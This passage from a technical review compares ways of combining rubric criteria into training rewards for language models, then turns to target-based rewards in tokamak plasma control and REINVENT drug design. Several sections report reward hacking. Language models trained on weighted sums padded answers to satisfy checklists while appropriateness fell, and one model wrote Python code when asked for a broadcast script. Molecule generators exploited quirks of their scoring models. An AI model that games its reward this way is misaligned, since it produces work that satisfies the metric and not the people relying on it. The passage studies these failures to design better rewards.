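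| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-must-hold groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
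| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, about a third. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 38% of the loss. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only 4%, so length alone does not explain the loss.

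Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, but this was a mild test. Critical criteria were 13.5% of all criteria. If all had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended up with about 38% of the total weight, even after the researchers removed the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria, so the others together could still outweigh them.

The table doesn't show that a strict all-or-nothing rule is necessary. In the partial-credit version, the judge gave each group a score from 0 to 3, and the results were about the same, so the researchers don't claim that the strict rule is better. In all the successful versions, the judge no longer gives each criterion a separate score to be added into the reward. The formula for marginal reward applies only to all-or-nothing groups, so it cannot explain why partial credit and a single overall score worked as well.

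The problem was also partly due to the checklists lacking a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding this criterion to every checklist was enough on its own to raise appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1. Some improvement was expected, since the new criterion covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria, but the results still show that a better list and a better combining rule can each recover part of the loss.

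A KL penalty helped most when combined with grouping. At a penalty strength of 0.01, the weighted sum reached an appropriateness of only 27.9, while ProRubric reached 48.0 with a coverage of 30.5. At 0.04, both stayed close to the untrained model and learned little.

Without the penalty, ProRubric's appropriateness is 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The reward still adds up the groups, so an answer can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. ProRubric's answers also averaged 9,800 characters, over three times the original length. In a repeat of the training, however, appropriateness fell more slowly under ProRubric, from 55.8 to 50.3 in the first 50 steps, compared with a fall to 35.9 under the weighted sum. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's.

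A simpler method, training the model to imitate published example answers, raised appropriateness to 66.3, higher than any of these rewards did. Each example was the best of six answers by checklist score. Coverage was about as high as with ProRubric. Choosing the best of six is a weak form of optimization, which may be why it did so little harm. But imitation hurt performance in other subjects. The 8-billion-parameter version lost 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while ProRubric gained 7.

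### Other subjects

The researchers also trained models for science, everyday dialogue and writing. To compare subjects, they used four general questions about each answer, including whether it addressed the main request first and whether it avoided needless material. The table shows the change in the resulting appropriateness score relative to the untrained model.

| Subject | Untrained score | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
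|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The differences partly reflect what the checklists require. Many medical criteria check only whether the answer mentions something, which a model can do without understanding it. Science criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy, so just naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited answers. However, the weighted sum still rewarded correct but unrequested material, and the answers became less focused.

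In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered as well as the combining rule. Science also had fewer criteria per question than the other subjects, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the subject from that of the checklist. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

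The weighted sum can work better when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how thoroughly a model surveys scientific literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. Across all seven benchmarks, however, ProRubric led by 1.3 points with the smaller model and 1.8 with the larger.

### An experiment in which strict rules lost

In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested strict rules on general and scientific questions. Their judge compared sampled answers in pairs and scored both on every criterion. A hard rule, such as a required format, scored 10 if met and 0 otherwise, while softer qualities scored from 0 to 10. In the standard version, each answer's total was a weighted sum of these scores. An answer gained 2 points for clearly beating another and 1 for narrowly beating it, and lost the same amounts when beaten.

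They compared this with a veto for broken hard rules and with the minimum rule. The table gives average results on six benchmarks for models with about 7, 8 and 30 billion parameters.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Sum with equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
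| Sum with weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, starting from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Training with the strict rules usually improved the model, but always less than training with either sum. On HealthBench, the minimum rule was only 0.1 to 1.1 points behind the equal-weight sum, but on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares whole answers to everyday instructions, it was about 13 points behind for each of the two Qwen3 models. Both strict rules left the largest model below its untrained AlpacaEval score of 63.4, while the equal-weight sum raised that score to 73.6.

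Focal Reward, which had the best averages, keeps the sum but moves weight away from criteria that the model already satisfies:

new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − P + ε)^γ

Here P measures how well the sampled answers satisfy the criterion, from 0 to 1. It is their average score on the criterion, weighted toward answers with a higher overall reward, divided by 10. The constant ε is small, and γ, which Huang and colleagues set to 2, controls how fast the weight shifts. If two criteria start with equal weights and have P values of 0.5 and 0.9, the first gets about 25 times the weight of the second. The method then rescales the weights to keep their total the same.

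In one example, a user asked the model to play Tong Chi Ming, a man living in the UK. The model trained on a fixed weighted sum wrote a detailed profile in the third person, which scored 2 out of 10 for speaking as the character. Focal Reward raised that criterion's share of the weight from 37.5% to 78.2%, and the resulting model answered in the first person and scored 10. The criterion now outweighed all the others combined, so the sum worked much like a strict requirement here.

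On criteria that were hard for the untrained models, Focal Reward raised the pass rate by 5 to 10 percentage points over the fixed sum. It also made answers 17% to 32% shorter. Continual adjustment of the weights seems essential. On the four general benchmarks, the smallest model averaged 48.6 when the weights kept changing. When they were frozen at their first adjusted values, it averaged 46.0, about the same as with the equal-weight sum.

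### The same idea with measured rewards

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* uses almost the same formula for aspects that a program can check. It multiplies each aspect's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the aspect's average reward across the whole training batch, as a fraction of the possible range. The method first rescales each aspect separately within the group of sampled answers, so that aspects with widely varying rewards don't dominate the total. Lu and colleagues' dynamic reward weighting also changes the weights during training.

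The researchers compared their method with fixed weights, using the same separate rescaling for both, on five mathematics benchmarks and three training setups. Their method was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on the AIME 2024 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 11.5% to 16.5%. Its answers exceeded the length limit more often in 10 comparisons, but never more than 1.7% of the time. In programming, the share of tests passed rose on three of four benchmarks.

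Another experiment trained a reasoning model to give shorter answers without losing accuracy. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| Fixed weights, separate rescaling | 42.6 | 487 |
| Focal Reward, adapted to these rewards | 45.3 | 574 |
| Saturation-based weights, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 | 856 |

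The new method slightly improved average accuracy while using 61% fewer tokens. But accuracy on the hardest problems, those from AIME 2024, fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, although every other trained model did even worse. Raising the exponent γ from 0.25 to 1 increased the reward for correctness and reduced the reward for length, so γ is another preference that developers have to set.

The researchers also tested the effect of a faulty measurement. They set the length reward to 0 for a random 30% of answers, which makes length look less satisfied than it is, so it gets more weight. Correctness fell by 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for fixed weights. Each result comes from a single run, and random errors are easier to withstand than a consistent error that a model can learn to exploit.

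### A veto that worked

In *CARE*, a veto gave better results than adding the same checks to a sum. At each training step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a good reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the model has exploited a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a check against it. For example, when a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast and the checklist required only "a script", the model wrote Python code. The new check required a broadcast script. Failing any such check sets the whole reward to 0.

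To isolate the effect of the veto, the researchers compared it with a version that averaged the new checks with the other criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base without the part of the method that adds ordinary quality criteria.

| Reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist, averaged | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| New checks, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| New checks with a veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
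| New checks with a veto, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The first benchmark tests difficult open-ended requests, and the other two test how well a model follows detailed instructions. The veto beat averaging by a small margin on all three. *CARE* also cites earlier work in which vetoes helped, including a 2025 method by Zenan Huang and co-authors. The veto rule that lost in Huang and colleagues' comparison comes from the same method.

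The last row shows how much a veto depends on the quality of its checks. With reference answers, human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about loopholes. Without them, agreement fell to 67.1%, and on two of the three benchmarks the model did worse than one trained on the fixed checklist.

### Why the results conflict

The studies measured different things. HealthBench coverage adds up the criteria an answer meets, so a surplus on easy criteria can hide a failure in evaluation, as in training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard judge whole answers and don't report whether each one got the decisive point right. In the medical experiment, coverage rose while appropriateness halved. Huang and colleagues' sum-trained models wrote answers three to six times as long as the untrained models' answers, an increase similar to the medical model's. Their answers may also have become less appropriate,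 which these benchmarks could not show.

But the choice of benchmarks can't fully explain the conflict. ProRubric also had a higher average benchmark score than the weighted sum, while the veto and minimum rules scored about 3 to 4 points below the equal-weight sum.

The size of the groups is a second difference. Suppose a checklist has 20 criteria, and an answer meets each one 85% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all 20 only 4% of the time, so there is a 73% chance that all eight sampled answers fail and GRPO gets no training signal from them. With groups of five criteria, an answer satisfies a given group 44% of the time, and the chance that all eight answers get the same result on that group is only about 1%.

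*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when ProRubric put the whole checklist into a single group, all the answers within about two thirds of the sampled sets received the same reward. Coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups, but appropriateness was no lower. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, every answer that broke a hard rule would have had a lowest score of 0, so a minimum rule would have given all such answers the same reward. The share of tied comparisons would show how much this mattered.

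Weighted sums can also weaken the training signal. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, sampled 16 answers to each HealthBench question and found that the reward variance was 0.10 for the weighted sum but between 0.16 and 0.20 for separate groups of criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. The sum varies less because high scores in one group tend to cancel low scores in another. The judge's random errors then make up a larger share of the remaining differences between rewards. GRPO's rescaling compensates for the smaller spread, but not for this larger share of error.

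Lan and colleagues therefore trained on one group of criteria at a time. This raised HealthBench scores at all four model sizes they tried, for example from 0.690 to 0.716 with Qwen3-4B. The result supports separating the groups, but the test again measured coverage.

Judge errors also affect strict rules more. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer loses 3% of its points on average under a sum. When all 20 criteria must hold, the same answer has a 46% chance of losing all its points. For a group of five criteria, the chance is 14%. This helps explain why vetoes worked in *CARE*, where they applied only to a few checks that the judge had compared with a good answer.

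The easiest way to investigate the conflict would be to score Huang and colleagues' models on the physicians' held-out criteria. If the models trained with strict rules did better on those criteria, the choice of benchmark would explain much of the disagreement.

A full test would use one starting model, one set of checklists and one judge, and vary the combining rule and the group size separately. It should include the fixed sum, the shifting weights of Focal Reward and the geometric mean, which neither study tested. The researchers would replace tied sets of answers with new samples until every rule had the same number of useful comparisons. They would then measure average benchmark scores and performance on critical criteria that training never used. If strict rules caught up on the benchmarks, their earlier losses would have come from a lack of signal. If they still trailed on the benchmarks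 but did better on the critical criteria, developers would have to choose between broad quality and avoiding serious failures. If they lost on both, a sum with shifting weights would be the better choice.

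## Target-based rewards in plasma control and drug design

Researchers in nuclear fusion and drug design already train learning systems on rewards that work like desirability functions. Plasma physicists can check after each experiment how close the plasma came to its targets. Drug designers mostly rely on predictions about molecules that nobody has made yet, so their results show more about what happens when the scores are unreliable.

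### Controlling a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, the very hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to control TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network reads about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. It learned in a simulator and then ran on the real machine without further training.

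*Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) lists 18 components that the reward can include, such as the electric current through the plasma and the distance between its boundary and the intended outline. For each component in use, the researchers convert the distance from the target into a score between 0 and 1. They combine the scores at every time step and scale the total so that a perfect one-second run earns 100. A run ends with a large negative reward if, for example, a coil current exceeds its limit.

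The score depends on two reference values, "good" and "bad", that the designers choose for each component. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a reward of this kind for an American tokamak. Its formula is equivalent to

score = 2 / (1 + 19^z), with a maximum of 1

where z = (error − good) / (bad − good). An error at or below the good value scores 1, and an error at the bad value scores 0.1. Derringer and Suich's function for minimizing a property has a similar cap, but this score never quite reaches 0, so even a badly misplaced plasma earns slightly more for moving closer.

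The table shows the scores for errors in the plasma's boundary. The original range has a good value of 0.5 cm and a bad value of 5 cm. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, later tried a narrower range, from 0 to 2.5 cm.

| Boundary error | Original range | Narrower range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
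| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

Degrave and colleagues combined the scores with either a geometric mean or a "smooth maximum". For scores s₁ to sₖ with weights w₁ to wₖ, the smooth maximum is

reward = (w₁s₁e^(αs₁) + … + wₖsₖe^(αsₖ)) / (w₁e^(αs₁) + … + wₖe^(αsₖ))

With α = 0 this is an ordinary weighted average. Despite the name, a strongly negative α brings it close to the minimum.

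The reward for DIII-D, the American machine, combines the average error of the boundary, the error of the plasma's magnetic center and the error of the X-point, where the boundary crosses itself. All three have a good value of 0 and a bad value of 8 cm, and α is −5. If the errors are 1, 2 and 4 cm, the scores are 0.82, 0.65 and 0.37. With equal weights, the reward is 0.46, while the plain average of the scores is 0.61. Training runs end early if an error exceeds 16 cm.

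The smooth maximum can lower the reward when a score improves, although according to Degrave and colleagues, both combining rules push hardest on the worst score while still encouraging progress on the others. With α = −5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the reward is 0.328. Raising the better score to 1.0 lowers the reward to 0.321, because the formula then gives that score even less weight. If the weaker score is stuck at 0.3, the reward is highest when the other score is 0.56. The effect is small and appears only when a score exceeds the combined reward by more than 0.2, but a developer who borrows the smooth maximum for language models should check for it. The geometric mean and the plain minimum never reward making a score worse.

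### Results on the machine

Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to aim for errors within 5,000 amperes (5 kA) for the plasma current and 2 cm for the boundary. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in their experiments.

| Plasma | Current error (kA) | Boundary error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of maneuvers | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Very elongated | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape planned for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
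| Negative triangularity (a reversed D shape) | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake" with two X-points | 0.50 | 0.65 |

All five plasmas met both aims, although the method for reconstructing the boundary is accurate only to about 1 cm. The snowflake's X-points were harder to place, with an error of 3.7 cm. In another experiment, the network kept two separate plasmas in the machine for the full 200 milliseconds.

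These results show that a system trained with this kind of reward can perform well on real equipment, but not how much the combining rule contributed, because the published training comparisons varied the network and computing power, not the rule.

The experiments also show that targets don't protect aspects the reward leaves out. One early reward had no term for keeping the currents in the two central coils similar. The controller used other coils to do part of their work, which put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The researchers then added a reward for keeping the two currents close together. Another reward covered only the plasma's position and current, but this was harmless because the controller produced a round plasma, which is naturally stable. Felici reports that designing the reward took some trial and error, but that one version eventually worked for most cases.

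A controller can earn a high total reward despite failing at one part of a task. In one of Tracey and colleagues' tasks, the controller had to stretch the plasma, move it and then form an X-point. The reward stayed at about 80 out of 100 for a long time, while the controller could hold the plasma but not form the X-point. The smooth maximum limits how much one aspect can compensate for another at each moment, but training adds up the rewards over time, so success in the other phases made up for this failure. Starting some simulated runs at later phases of the task cut the time needed to reach a reward of 96 from about 40 hours to 10.

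### Narrower targets

Tracey and colleagues tested whether narrower ranges would make the controllers more accurate. The table shows average errors in simulation over five training runs. In the snowflake task, they changed only the range for the X-points.

| Task | Range during training | Boundary error (cm) | X-point error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a steady shape | Original | 0.57 | – |
| Hold a steady shape | Narrow | 0.20 | – |
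| Hold a steady shape | Gradually narrowed | 0.49 | – |
| Form a snowflake | Original | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| Form a snowflake | Narrow from the start | 4.54 | 1.20 |
| Form a snowflake | Original, then narrow | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Form a snowflake | Original, with extra training | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The narrow range worked well when the plasma started close to its target. When the controller first had to create a complicated shape, the same range usually prevented it from learning. Reducing an error from 5 to 4 cm raises the score by 0.08 under the original range but by only 0.01 under the narrow one. The smooth maximum made this worse, because a very low X-point score dominated the reward, so progress on the boundary barely changed it. Training with the original range first and narrowing it afterward avoided the problem. This made the X-points more accurate than extra training on the original range did,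 but the boundary and current slightly less accurate, though not significantly so in the statistical sense.

For the steady shape, the narrow range halved the boundary error in simulation, from 0.350 to 0.178 cm, but on the real machine, TCV, the error was 0.863 cm, compared with 0.698 cm for a controller trained with the original range. This resembles over-optimization, with the simulator as the proxy. The original range gave no extra reward for reducing the error below 0.5 cm, which may have kept the controller from exploiting details of the simulator that the machine does not share. However, the comparison is based on a single run of each controller. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range covered in training, and that the controller trained with the narrow range was less robust to this.

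The snowflake result was better. The X-point error on the machine was 1.74 cm, down from 3.66 cm with the 2022 controller, but the plasma became unstable and the run ended about 0.6 seconds after the network took over. In simulation, the error had fallen to 0.27 cm. Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check* reports that outside scientists also expected wider adoption to depend on better simulators.

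### Scoring drug candidates

A drug has to act on the right protein, reach the right part of the body and be possible to make. Chemists often combine such requirements in a multiparameter score. In 2010 Wager and colleagues introduced one for drugs that act on the central nervous system (CNS), based on 119 marketed drugs and 108 candidates. According to *Experimental and Computational Methods to Assess Central Nervous System Penetration*, each of six calculated properties gets a score from 0 (unfavorable) to 1 (favorable). The properties are molecular weight, polar surface area, the number of hydrogen-bond donors, basicity and two measures of how readily the molecule dissolves in fat. The scores add up to between 0 and 6, and 74% of the marketed drugs reach at least 4.

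Because the scores are added, a molecule can fail completely on two properties and still reach 4. Solubility in fat also has a large influence on the total, since two of the six properties measure it. Different software can calculate different values for the same molecule, which can change its total.

*Quantitative Structural Thresholds for Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability Derived from Experimental logBB Measurements* tested how well the score identifies molecules that enter the brain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a cutoff of 4 achieved 0.625, while a single limit on polar surface area achieved 0.731. The researchers had to approximate two of the six properties, so the original score might do better. Still, bounding and combining several properties may not predict better than the best one alone.

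### How REINVENT combines properties

Chemists can use such scores to rank existing molecules, and a generator can use them as a reward. REINVENT is an open-source program that writes molecules as strings of text, one symbol at a time, and learns by reinforcement learning to write higher-scoring ones. According to *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT*, the drug company AstraZeneca uses it in most of its drug discovery programs.

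The program first converts each property to a score between 0 and 1, usually with an S-shaped curve. It can join two such curves when the target has both a lower and an upper limit. For example, one benchmark in *Scaffold Hopping with Generative Reinforcement Learning* rewarded molecules whose weight was within 60 grams per mole of a reference molecule's.

The user then chooses a combining rule. *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* gives the weighted product, which is a geometric mean with weights:

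(s₁^w₁ × … × sₖ^wₖ)^(1 / (w₁ + … + wₖ))

The alternative is a weighted average. *Sample efficient reinforcement learning with active learning for molecular design* explains that, under either rule, REINVENT multiplies the result by separate penalty scores. A filter for unwanted chemical structures can therefore rule out a molecule even when the other scores are averaged.

*E-GuARD* uses a weighted sum to generate molecules that might interfere with laboratory tests, as training examples for a program that detects them. The sum gives a weight of 0.8 to the predicted chance of interference and 0.2 to a score for suitable molecular weight. A molecule that scores 0 for molecular weight can still receive up to 0.8, whereas the weighted product would give it 0.

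*SyntheMol-RL* used the weighted product to search for antibiotics. Solubility, ease of synthesis and molecular weight each scored 1 if the molecule met a threshold and 0 otherwise, while predicted antibacterial activity kept its full scale. The researchers tried weights of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 for activity, and a weight of 5 produced the most hits.

These weights could change only the spacing between molecules' scores, not their ranking. A molecule that misses a threshold scores 0 whatever the weight, and among the rest, the more active one always scores higher.

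| Weight on activity | Reward at predicted activity of 0.1 | Reward at predicted activity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

With a weight of 1, a nearly inactive molecule earns more than half of the maximum reward, so improving it adds less reward. The number of hits therefore depended on the shape of the reward, even though the order of preference stayed the same.

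Chemists also change the scores during a project. In *Applying Deep-Learning-Driven De Novo Design to Hit Identification*, a first run of REINVENT did not produce what the researchers wanted. They then narrowed the range for the score of how well a molecule fits the target protein, penalized molecules that lacked a particular bond to the protein, and raised the weight on this structural part from 1 to 5 or 10. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes such revisions as normal, because predictions contain errors and priorities shift as a drug program advances.

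REINVENT supports both products and sums, so its wide use is not evidence that products work better. A fair comparison would change only the combining rule and then test the resulting molecules.

### Exploiting a bounded score

Renz and colleagues (2019) tested whether molecule generators exploit the model that scores them in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. The reward was a predicted probability, so it could not exceed 1. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe the design and repeat the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

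Renz and colleagues took three public datasets of molecules known to be active or inactive against a particular protein. They split each dataset in half and trained three models of the same type to predict activity:

- an optimization model, trained on one half, whose score served as the reward
- a model control, trained on the same half with a different random seed
- a data control, trained on the other half

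Each model consisted of many decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active. If a generator found molecules that really were active, all three scores should rise together. With three different generators, the optimization score rose, but the control scores leveled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one model or its training data.

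Langevin and colleagues disputed this explanation. They set aside 10% of each dataset, added close chemical relatives of those molecules and scored the combined set with all three models. The models already disagreed about these molecules, which no generator had optimized. Among the molecules with the highest optimization scores, the average gap between the optimization and data-control scores was about 0.3. For the protein EGFR, the top molecules had optimization scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data-control scores below 0.2. During generation, the control scores stayed within the range expected from this initial disagreement.

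The datasets were small. The EGFR dataset contained 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each half had about 20 active examples. Langevin and colleagues then built two cases in which the models agreed from the start. In one, they divided pairs of similar molecules between the halves. In the other, they used more trees and required each tree to base its decisions on more examples. They also started the generators from molecules like those in the training data. The gap between the scores largely disappeared.

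The dispute is about what causes the gap, and Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that generators may still exploit a model's quirks. Whatever the cause, a high score from one model was poor evidence of activity, which is a problem for drug designers. The upper limit of 1 didn't help, because the errors lay within the rewarded range. The experiment rewarded only one aspect, so it doesn't test rules for combining aspects.

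Renz and colleagues suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. This form of early stopping requires setting aside data that could have improved the scoring model. Langevin and colleagues proposed checking that equally good models agree on high-scoring molecules before using one as a reward. Even then, some generated molecules were chemically implausible, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds. All the models predicted activity, so checking their agreement could not reveal a fault in an aspect that none of them measured.

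Later projects update the scoring model during the search. In each round, *E-GuARD* generates 25,000 molecules, selects the 250 that seem most informative, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. Retraining can correct the model's errors only if the new labels are accurate. Other projects add checks outside the reward. The *SyntheMol-RL* researchers sent the 20 molecules with the highest predicted activity to two chemical suppliers for manual review, and the researchers who revised their REINVENT scores later made and tested molecules in the laboratory.
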